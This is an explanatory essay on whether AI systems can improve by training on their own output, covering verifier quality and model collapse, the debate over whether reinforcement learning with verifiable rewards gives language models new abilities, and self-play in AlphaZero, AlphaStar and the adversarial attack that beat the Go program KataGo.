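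Zenil and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in a second experiment with hidden rules. In the closed condition, a program added its own predictions to the evidence for 14 rounds. It remained perfectly consistent with this evidence, but its accuracy on later digits stayed at about 54%, so self-consistency was not a sign of progress. When the program instead received the true digit at one random position per round, its accuracy rose to 99%. When it chose the position it was most uncertain about, accuracy reached 100%. But the "verifier" in this experiment gave the program correct answers, which is more help than most verifiers provide.

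Zenil writes that open-ended domains have no perfect verifier, and that a learned judge (a model trained to rate outputs) inherits the original problem. This is plausible for a judge that learns only from the outputs of the model it rates. But a judge can also learn from human ratings or experimental results, which add outside information. The discriminator in a generative adversarial network, for instance, learns from real images as well as generated ones.

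An imperfect verifier can still be useful for a while. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, except for one wrong answer that it always accepts. The model starts with 20% correct answers, 1% that error and 79% other errors. If each new model exactly matches the mix of accepted answers, accuracy rises to about 91% after six rounds because the verifier filters out most of the other errors. Accuracy then falls because the error that always passes keeps gaining on the correct answers. It drops below half after 29 rounds and to about 9% after 50.

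Recent theory examines when the benefit outweighs the harm. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses linear regression, in which a model estimates the coefficients of a linear formula from noisy data. In the short term, retraining on verified output can make the model strictly better or worse, depending on how many samples the model generates, how biased the verifier is, and how strictly the verifier selects. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (October 2026) studies the same problem without any additional real answers. It varies the verifier's threshold relative to the starting model's error, which is roughly √(d/n) for d coefficients and n real examples. With 100 coefficients and 10,000 examples, that is 0.1. A verifier that tolerates errors much larger than this would reject almost nothing and so could do little to improve the model.

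Selection can also cause the loss of variety that it is meant to prevent. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations that have little data and cannot see one another's. Each selects generated samples that resemble its own narrow data, so the selection reflects that data instead of the wider world. Diversity declines towards collapse, following a power law. A perfect verifier would stabilise the training, so this result supports Zenil's concern about imperfect verifiers, at least those with narrow knowledge.

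A judge from another model family may still share some of the model's blind spots. Zenil and colleagues had 26 versions of language models from five families predict sequences of digits, and compared their predictions with the closest mixture of simple rules. The parts of the predictions that no mixture could explain correlated at 0.47 between models in the same family and 0.29 between models in different families. The researchers call this finding exploratory, because they chose the test after an earlier one had found no family effect, and their method may have produced part of the correlation.

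The wider literature suggests that the quality of the verifier matters a great deal. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals used for self-improvement, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's self-assessment at the bottom. Methods with higher-ranked signals showed more improvement. Training on self-generated data worked for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and deteriorated where no program could. This was not a controlled comparison, and improvement is also easiest to demonstrate on tasks with checkable answers.

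Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed measures improvement against a fixed external evaluator. Scientific research fits this scheme less easily, because a scientist studying an unfamiliar process must also decide what to measure and which experiment would distinguish between competing explanations. Zenil and colleagues think that an AI system could do this and remain open to correction, since it can choose an experiment without controlling the result. They say a system would count against their position if it only matched distributions, with no independent evaluation or equivalent of building and testing explanations, yet kept making externally verified discoveries in changing domains.

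## Whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities

A language model can improve by training on its own answers if a verifier determines which ones to reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does this for tasks such as mathematics, where the verifier checks the answer, and programming, where it runs tests. The verifier is an external signal, so the theorems about closed loops don't apply, but it can only reward answers the model has already produced. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities. Some think it only makes the model more reliable at tasks it could already do with enough attempts, which is the testable version of confinement.

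### How a group of attempts becomes a training signal

Many RLVR systems use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the verifier gives attempt i a reward r_i, which is 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then computes a group-normalised advantage for each attempt:

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

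Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

If every attempt fails, every reward equals the group's average of 0, so every advantage is 0. (Programmers add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that such a problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. If every attempt succeeds, the problem also contributes nothing, but then the model has little left to learn from it.

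Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and each group contains 16 attempts. All 16 fail with a probability of 0.999^16, so about 98.4% of groups give no signal. Nearly all the others contain exactly one success, which makes the average reward 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation about 0.242. The successful attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242 = 3.87, and each of the 15 failures has −0.26. If half of the attempts had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of +1 and each failure −1.

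GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a rare success, but only after one occurs. If training presents the problem 100 times, there is still a 20% chance that all 1,600 attempts fail. If the model solves the problem only once in a million attempts, the first success will take about 62,500 groups on average.

### What a model can solve in many attempts

Researchers often test whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems by measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is. When k is large, pass@k approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

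Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 11% to 45%. But the base model would almost certainly solve both problems given 256 attempts at each, while the trained model would solve only A, so average pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

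Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to the summary in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), models trained with RLVR did better than their base models when k was small, but the base models matched or overtook them when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do. On this view, RLVR "sharpens" a model by moving probability towards solutions it could already find.

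Pass@k can't show which problems a model has gained or lost. In one comparison, a model solved 12 of 50 language questions both before and after RLVR, but only ten of the solved questions were the same. Wu and colleagues therefore compare models question by question. They give the base model and the trained model the same number of attempts, text-generation settings and verifier. They then group the questions by which models solve them at least once: both, only the trained model, only the base model, or neither.

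One of the trained models was ProRL-1.5B-v2, which has 1.5 billion weights and comes from a project that prolonged reinforcement learning in the hope of finding new solutions. With up to 8,192 attempts per question, both it and its base model solved 2,388 questions, and neither solved 793. ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 questions that its base model did not, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed to solve 175 that its base model did.

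Chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference. If one model took the same test twice, questions it rarely solves would appear as gains or losses, but in about equal numbers. But the ratio of 175 to 48 exaggerates the harm, because the base model already solved three quarters of the questions, so more questions could be lost than gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 6.8% of the questions its base model could solve and gained 5.7% of those it couldn't.

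Each of the other seven trained models also lost more questions than it gained overall, though often by a small margin. One model with 14 billion weights lost 23 questions and gained 8, and another of the same size lost 23 and gained 16.

Graph colouring shows that RLVR can make a model much more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. On a hard version, a ProRL model solved 96% of the puzzles in one attempt, compared with 12% for its base model. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both models solved all of them.

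On networks with 20 points, the base model solved none of the puzzles in one attempt and 90% in 4,096, while the ProRL model solved 88% in one attempt and all of them in eight. Wu and colleagues count this as an expansion, but the base model was still catching up, so more attempts might have changed their conclusion. A task called boxnet provides better evidence of expansion. After 16,384 attempts, the ProRL model had solved 49% of the problems and the base model 35%, and the gap had stayed about the same since 2,048 attempts.

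The opposite happened on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems. The base model solved 28 of them (93.3%) within 8,192 attempts, while ProRL-1.5B-v1, an earlier version of the same trained model, solved 25 (83.3%).

The researchers call the overall pattern an "invisible leash", but they do not claim that a trained model is strictly confined to what its base model could do. They measure what each model solves in a limited number of attempts, and they accept that training can raise the probability of a solution from negligible to high enough for the model to reach it.

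They also prove that rewarding correct answers need not cause any losses. In an idealised version of RLVR, training multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor and reduces the probability of the wrong ones. If correct answers start with a total probability of c, they end with

e^β c / (1 − c + e^β c),

where β determines how strongly training favours them. With c = 0.001 and e^β = 1,000, the probability rises from 0.1% to about 50%. No correct answer becomes less likely, so pass@k cannot fall for any k. The losses in the experiments must therefore come from ways in which real training departs from this ideal. One probable reason is that a network uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Another is that GRPO reinforces only the correct answers that happen to occur in its samples.

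Another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that the loss is avoidable. They trained the same base model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, kept or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six tests. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, reduced it on four. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, the DAPO model solved 41% in one attempt and 55% within 256, while the fine-tuned model solved 36% and 67%. Both methods use gradient descent on a fixed objective, so the difference must come from something else, such as the extra information in a worked solution.

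The same study found that a model's reasoning steps can become more varied while its final answers become less varied. After ProRL training, the average entropy of the next token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Accuracy rose from 55% to 65%. Greater variety in a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model is considering more conclusions.

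### Rewarding partial success

A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so a natural test of confinement is a task on which the model always fails at first. Sun and colleagues built one from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player designs factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for describing the factories and wrote new kinds of puzzles, so the model couldn't have read the solutions during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

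The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress. The researchers then rewarded each program according to the share of tests it passed. If four programs pass 2, 3, 3 and 6 of ten tests, an all-or-nothing reward gives all four an advantage of 0. With partial rewards, the average reward is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67, and training can favour the program that passed six tests.

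Partial rewards weren't enough by themselves. Progress stopped after about 100 training steps, when fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. A likely reason is that partial rewards can reinforce a wrong approach. For example, a factory that accepts every robot passes every test where accepting is correct.

Sun and colleagues therefore used partial rewards as a warm-up, then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the success rate stayed below 1%. Then it rose suddenly to nearly 100%, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles, none of which were among its 742 training puzzles. The researchers call this jump "grokking", a term for sudden generalisation after a long period of little visible progress.

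A defender of confinement could reply that 128 failures do not prove a solution was inaccessible. If the model failed all 128 attempts on each of the 100 test puzzles, we can be 95% confident only that its average success rate was below about 0.023%. Several thousand more attempts might have produced a success. But ordinary RLVR did not find and reinforce such successes, and changing the reward took the model from no observed successes to near-certain success. If that counts as sharpening, the claim that RLVR only sharpens is compatible with very large improvements.

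The new information in this experiment came from the tests, not from solutions shown to the model. The tests had always distinguished between better and worse failures, but the all-or-nothing reward discarded that information.

The researchers, not the model, found the way past the dead end, since they decided when to change the reward. But they could have written the whole schedule into the training program beforehand. Training would then have followed a fixed rule from start to finish, and the model would still have learned to solve the puzzles without having to question its objective.

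The method also has limits. On a harder family of puzzles, partial rewards rose a little and then stalled, and the model never passed all the tests. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the warm-up with training on easier puzzles. Practice on recognising patterns in the tape prepared the model for the target puzzles, but practice on reading the colours as binary numbers did not, even though the two kinds were about equally hard. Someone therefore has to find an intermediate task that resembles the target in the right way.

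Sun and colleagues also tested how far the new abilities extend. They trained the same model to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a moving or rotating box, with one feature of the motion at a time. Afterwards, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had trained on separately, compared with almost none before. On harder versions of the problems it had trained on, its success rate fell from 50–75% on the easiest of these to single digits on the hardest. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of insight, such as recognising starting conditions that make the ball repeat the same path forever.

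### Combining skills the model already has

The bouncing-ball results suggest that reinforcement learning may be especially good at combining skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly with biographies of invented people. Some facts about these people were in the model's training data, and others appeared only in a text supplied with the question. A typical question asks what the business partner of a company's chief editor does for a living. The supplied text names the editor, but the model has to remember who her partner is and what he does.

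Answering such a question takes two skills, recalling learned facts and reading new ones. The researchers trained one version of a 1.5-billion-weight model on questions that each required only one of these skills, and another on questions that combined them. Both versions learned from worked answers, without reinforcement learning. The version trained on combined questions answered 90% correctly when the chain of relationships was familiar, but only 18% when it included a relationship that no training question had used. The version trained on separate skills scored 35% and 24% in those two cases.

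The researchers then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on combined questions. For the version that had started with combined questions, this mostly improved reliability, because the model from before reinforcement learning could match it within 32 attempts. For the version that had started with separate skills, the model trained with reinforcement learning remained ahead even at 512 attempts. When the researchers left out either skill, reinforcement learning improved combined reasoning much less.

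Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can create a new skill if the model already has its components, and that otherwise it only amplifies existing skills. The claim that the combined skill was absent at the start seems too strong, because the version with two separate skills already answered between a quarter and a third of the combined questions correctly. But it could not answer some of them even in 512 attempts.

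The model's remaining mistakes also changed. Before reinforcement learning, 86% of the errors the researchers examined began with a fact in the supplied text. Afterwards, 70% began with a fact the model had to remember, and they came later in the chain. The model seems to have learned to connect the text with its memory, and then to have failed where that memory had gaps.

Every fact needed for an answer was thus already in the weights or in the question. The verifier added information about which combinations led to correct answers. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why their models could solve new problems after training. A base model may colour many nodes of a network correctly but rarely complete the whole colouring without a mistake, and rewarding complete solutions could train it to coordinate the steps.

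Recombination matters more in mathematics than in a question about someone's job, because a new proof can consist entirely of familiar steps in an order that nobody has tried. These experiments show that a model can gain a new ability by combining ones it already has, but they don't show that RLVR can find long combinations like those in a proof.

### Learning from a few worked solutions

A teacher can help with problems that give no partial rewards and can't be solved by easily combining existing skills. Cai and colleagues first gave each model 256 attempts at a set of training problems. They selected some that the model solved only after many attempts and some that it never solved. They then told a separate teacher model to write a worked solution to each, checking its reasoning halfway through and exploring at least one alternative. The student model trained on these solutions and then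 with ordinary GRPO. The researchers repeated the process three times, using 20 to 43 worked solutions per round.

Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base model, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The worked solutions came from a training set separate from the test problems, so the students could not have scored better just by memorising the teacher's answers.

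Individual results varied widely around these averages. Ordinary RLVR reduced the pass@256 of a Llama model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 74% to 55%. But it raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 from 12% to 37%, slightly above the teacher-assisted method's result. Even without a teacher, RLVR can therefore increase the share of problems a model solves in 256 attempts, although in this experiment it did so unpredictably.

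The result shows that a model may need only a little outside help to overcome its limits, but not that it can do so alone, since the teacher brought in information from outside the student. The 20 to 43 solutions couldn't cover all the methods needed for the test problems, so they must have helped indirectly, perhaps by demonstrating ways of reasoning that reinforcement learning then made more reliable.

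It is hard to say how much the teacher contributed, because the method also changed which problems the model practised on, and Cai and colleagues report no results for the worked solutions alone or the new selection of problems alone. Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved 20% of MATH500 in one attempt but 92% within 256 attempts, so something other than mathematical ability, such as the format of its answers, may have lowered its one-attempt score.

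### Losing solutions early and finding them later

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that both sides may be right about different stages of training. Their explanation starts from the scores that softmax turns into token probabilities. If the model chooses token v with probability π(v), and choosing it has an advantage of A(v), then the expected change in its score is

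η π(v) [(1 − π(v)) A(v) − sum of π(u) A(u) over all other tokens u],

where η is the learning rate. If the advantages average to zero over the model's choices, this simplifies to η π(v) A(v). A token's score therefore changes very slowly if the model almost never chooses it, however good it is.

Suppose that a model can begin a solution with one of three methods. A familiar method leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, a poor method never does, and a rare method does 90% of the time. At first, the model chooses them with probabilities of 49%, 50% and 1%, so the average reward is 0.303. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.297 for the familiar method, −0.303 for the poor one and +0.597 for the rare one. Multiplying each advantage by its method's probability gives changes in score of about +0.146, −0.152 and +0.006. The familiar method's score rises 24 times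 as fast as the rare method's, although the rare method is better.

Yao and colleagues call this the exploitation stage. The model stops using the poor method and comes to rely on the familiar one, while the probability of the rare method hardly changes or even falls. The model can therefore lose solutions it could previously reach.

Now suppose the model has stopped using the poor method and chooses the familiar method 99% of the time. The average reward is 0.603, slightly above the 0.6 that the familiar method earns. The familiar method now has a negative advantage, while the rare one has an advantage of about +0.3. Each time the model tries the rare method, training tends to shift probability towards it. In this exploration stage, prolonged training can bring new solutions within reach.

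The account fits the long wait and sudden rise in the Manufactoria experiment. A rare success has little effect at first, but each reinforcement makes the next success more likely, so progress speeds up. The account also explains why the wait may never end. If the model would use the better method only once in a billion attempts, it will probably never try it, and so never get the expected gain in the formula.

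Other results fit the two-stage account less well. Wu and colleagues followed a model through 300 steps of DAPO training. On a set of olympiad problems, the number of newly solved problems fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number the model could no longer solve rose from 22 to 61. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, gains exceeded losses at some intermediate points, but losses exceeded gains by the end. The two-stage account predicts the opposite order, with losses first and gains later. Its defenders can answer that 300 steps were too few, since the Manufactoria model needed more than that after its warm-up. But unless they specify how long the first stage should last, they could give the same answer to almost any failed prediction.

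The mathematics also covers only the choice of a single token, but a solution may contain thousands. A rare method may begin with an ordinary-looking step and be rare only because of the combination of many later steps. The two stages might then overlap, with the model already settled on some steps while it is still exploring others.

Yao and colleagues propose training only on attempts that do worse than their group's average. Making a failed choice less likely makes the alternatives more likely, including rare ones. They report that this improves accuracy about as much as standard methods do and keeps most of the base model's variety.

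### Limits of the measurements

Pass@k can count lucky guesses as solutions. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and verifiers often check only the final answer. If a model that cannot solve a problem outputs the right number once in 1,000 attempts, it is almost certain to do so at least once in 8,192. Lucky guesses could therefore explain some of the problems that base models appear to solve at very large k, and so some of the apparent losses after RLVR. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false acceptances can affect their counts. They also cite research in which RLVR compares more favourably with the base model when the reasoning is checked as well as the answer.

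Problems with format can have the opposite effect, making a model that has only learned to write its answers properly appear to have gained a new ability. The base model in the ProRL comparison often gave answers that the verifier couldn't read, such as a fraction in the wrong notation or digits without the required spaces. The ProRL model had trained on similar tasks and usually followed the expected format. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and corrected many of these differences before counting successes.

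The choice of base model matters too. The ProRL models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned from a much larger model's solutions. It could already solve 91% of the mathematics questions in the comparison, which left few for reinforcement learning to add. Manufactoria was designed to leave much more room for improvement. Part of the disagreement between the studies may reflect how much their models still had to learn.

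All the models in the tests of new solutions are small by current standards, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. A larger model probably has more component skills to combine and solves more problems often enough to learn from its successes. It may also leave fewer problems unsolved on standard tests, which would make new abilities harder to detect. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger in the largest systems.

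## Self-play in games

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually gives a model a fixed set of problems, but in self-play the opponent is a copy of the learner, so the task gets harder as the learner improves. The objective is always to win, but the positions in the training games change. Programs that learn this way play chess and Go better than any human, which is strong evidence against the premise of confinement. They also provide some of the best evidence for the premise of shared limits, because years of self-play left the strongest public Go program with a weakness that amateurs can learn to avoid.

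### How AlphaZero learns from its own games

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learns chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how a neural network, a search, the games and an update to the weights form a loop.

The network receives a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a number v that estimates the result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). The weights start at random, so the first estimates are worthless.

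Monte Carlo tree search then improves on the network's move probabilities. For every move in a training game, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations, each of which follows one possible line of play. At each step, a simulation favours moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far and that have been tried few times. The network estimates the value of the position at the end of the line, unless the game is over and the rules determine the result. AlphaZero then picks its move at random, with each move's probability π proportional to the number of simulations that began with it.

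Both sides choose their moves in this way until the game ends with a result z. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − (sum of π log p over all moves) + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicted a value of 0.2 and the player lost, this term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The last term discourages large weights; θ stands for all the weights and c is a constant. The next games use the updated network for both players.

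Suppose the network gives a quiet move a probability of 5%, but the search spends half its simulations on it because it leads to good positions. Gradient descent then raises the move's softmax score in proportion to the difference, 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. In reinforcement learning without a search, a good choice that the model rarely makes gains very little at first. AlphaZero can raise the probability of such a move as soon as the search shows that it is good. But the search uses the network's probabilities to choose which moves to explore, so it may miss a good move whose probability is tiny. Silver and colleagues add random noise to the probabilities at the current position to encourage exploration.

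AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised processors. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. Once fully trained, it played a match against Stockfish, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none, even though it examined only about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined about 70 million.

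This is hard to reconcile with the testable version of confinement, since the base model here is a network with random weights. A player choosing moves at random would practically never beat Stockfish, but at first AlphaZero only had to beat another random player. In Go, one side always wins, so even a game between two very weak players has a result to learn from. But a language model that fails every attempt at a hard problem has no successful attempt to learn from.

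A defender of confinement could correctly reply that each improvement was accessible from the one before. The same is true of a student who starts with the rules and becomes a grandmaster. If confinement allows anything that a long series of accessible steps can reach, we can no longer use it to predict where training must stop.

AlphaZero's abilities are narrow, however. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. The method also needs an external signal, the rules of the game, which a computer must be able to apply to any position to look ahead and to determine the winner.

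### What the programs found

AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, learned partly from human games. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. A program that only played moves as often as humans do would therefore almost never have chosen it.

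A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. Ke said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that a few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely from self-play, beat Master 89–11. Go programs therefore didn't need human games to surpass human players.

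Much of what self-play produces is already familiar to human players. AlphaZero independently found the 12 most common human chess openings and played them often during training. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that its network came to represent many human chess concepts without ever seeing a human game. This suggests that people and AlphaZero discovered some of the same facts about chess.

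To look for ideas that people had not discovered, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, examined the long list of numbers with which the network represents a position internally. They compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines it rejected. A concept, in their method, is a short list of weightings that gives the preferred line a higher score at every step. If c is the concept and a⁺ and a⁻ are the network's internal numbers for the two lines, the requirement is

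c · a⁺ ≥ c · a⁻ at every step.

The researchers kept a concept only if studying examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero find the final version's moves in new positions. The concept also had to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in grandmasters' games. This second requirement only roughly tests novelty, because players may know an idea but seldom get the chance to use it.

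Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king's position. It then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that works only because the pawn has moved. Players already knew each of these ideas, but Schut and colleagues consider the combination new.

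Four players are too few to establish how well such concepts can be taught, and the puzzles before and after the lesson may have differed in difficulty. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is very probably good but may not be the best.

Go players seem to have learned on a larger scale from programs trained by self-play. *Computers and chess masters* summarises research in which the quality of professional players' decisions was fairly stable until a free one appeared in 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly. This suggests that the program caused the improvement and that it had found something useful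 to people.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves. His main measures used the first two moves of each game, so they could miss changes in later moves. Still, self-play seems to have refined much of human opening theory rather than overturned it.

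### Why self-play can go round in circles

As rock-paper-scissors shows, a player can keep beating its previous version without becoming harder to beat. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The expected scores against this opponent are:

- rock: s − p
- paper: r − s
- scissors: p − r

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always chooses the best reply to its latest version cycles through the three options, playing each one third of the time over a full cycle. Against an opponent who chooses each option at random with probability one third, every option has an expected score of zero. When both players choose this way, they are at the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

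In G. W. Brown's fictitious play, published in 1951, the learner chooses the best reply to the average of all past play in each round, rather than to the latest choice. If it starts with rock and keeps its current choice whenever two are equally good, it then plays paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times, paper 12 times and so on. The runs get longer because a longer history takes more rounds to shift, but each new run is a smaller share of all rounds played. After 1,306 rounds, the shares of rock, paper and scissors are 31%, 33% and 36%. After about 134,500 rounds, all three are within a quarter of a percentage point of one third.

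The learner's current choice is still a single option that an opponent can beat. Only the average of its choices over time approaches the equilibrium, so a learner that discards its past versions loses that average. AlphaZero generates its games with only the latest network, so in principle it is vulnerable to this problem.

It was less clear whether the problem affects strong players of real games, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found that it does in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They mention an earlier argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. On that argument, circles would be a problem for beginners, and players trained by self-play would outgrow them.

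### Training against a population

One remedy is to keep old opponents and add new ones trained to find weaknesses. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, by training a population of agents called a league. The main agents, which were meant to be strong against everyone, played current and past members of the league, and more often those that tended to beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained either to beat only the current main agents or to find strategies that worked against the league as a whole. DeepMind added frozen copies of the exploiters to the league, so the main agents had to keep dealing with the weaknesses the exploiters had found.

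Rock-paper-scissors shows why old opponents are useful. If the main agent always plays rock, an exploiter will learn to play paper. In ordinary self-play, the main agent can answer with scissors and forget how to deal with rock. In a league that contains all three, scissors wins one match, draws one and loses one. The same is true of rock and paper, so the agent has no reason to keep switching.

Agents in such a league can all learn by gradient descent on the same fixed objective and still develop different strategies, because they must beat different opponents. But a league can protect its main agents only from weaknesses that one of its members discovers. Wang and colleagues suggest that populations may be more robust than ordinary self-play but require more computation.

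### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns through self-play, much as AlphaZero does. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it.

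The researchers froze KataGo's weights, so it could not adapt. The adversary could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's weights. The adversary's tree search used that network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in ordinary self-play assumes its opponent plays the way it does. The adversary trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

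The adversary started with random weights and would have lost nearly every game against a full-strength KataGo. It therefore first played a version from early in KataGo's training, then a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold. Later, the researchers increased the number of positions KataGo could search before each move, called visits.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then programmed KataGo not to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

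They repeated the training against the protected version, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, usually around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it at once, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers the estimate only one move before the capture.

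This "cyclic" adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the protection against passing, so the protection had not created the weakness. With 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary's training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

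The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. The three form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, even though such cycles were expected to be rare at this level of skill.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to use the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program unaffiliated with the research team. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He and others also used the attack against Go programs from other developers. So the adversary had found a general strategy that a person could understand, not just a sequence of moves that worked against only one network.

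### Why KataGo had not found the weakness itself

For KataGo to learn the danger through self-play, one copy would have to surround the other's ring. But both copies use the same network. If it rates the ring as safe, the attacking copy is unlikely to try to capture it and the defending copy does nothing to save it, so few games contain the capture that would correct the mistake. This is an inference from how the training works, but it fits KataGo's high estimates of its chances in lost positions. It also helps explain why extra search only partly fixed the problem, since the search relies on the network's estimates wherever it does not reach the capture.

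This is strong evidence that copies of a system share its limits. A blind spot in one copy of KataGo was also in its opponent, and more games between them did not remove it. This happened even though exact rules determined the winner, which is not the case when two language models argue. An external signal can't correct errors in situations the players never reach.

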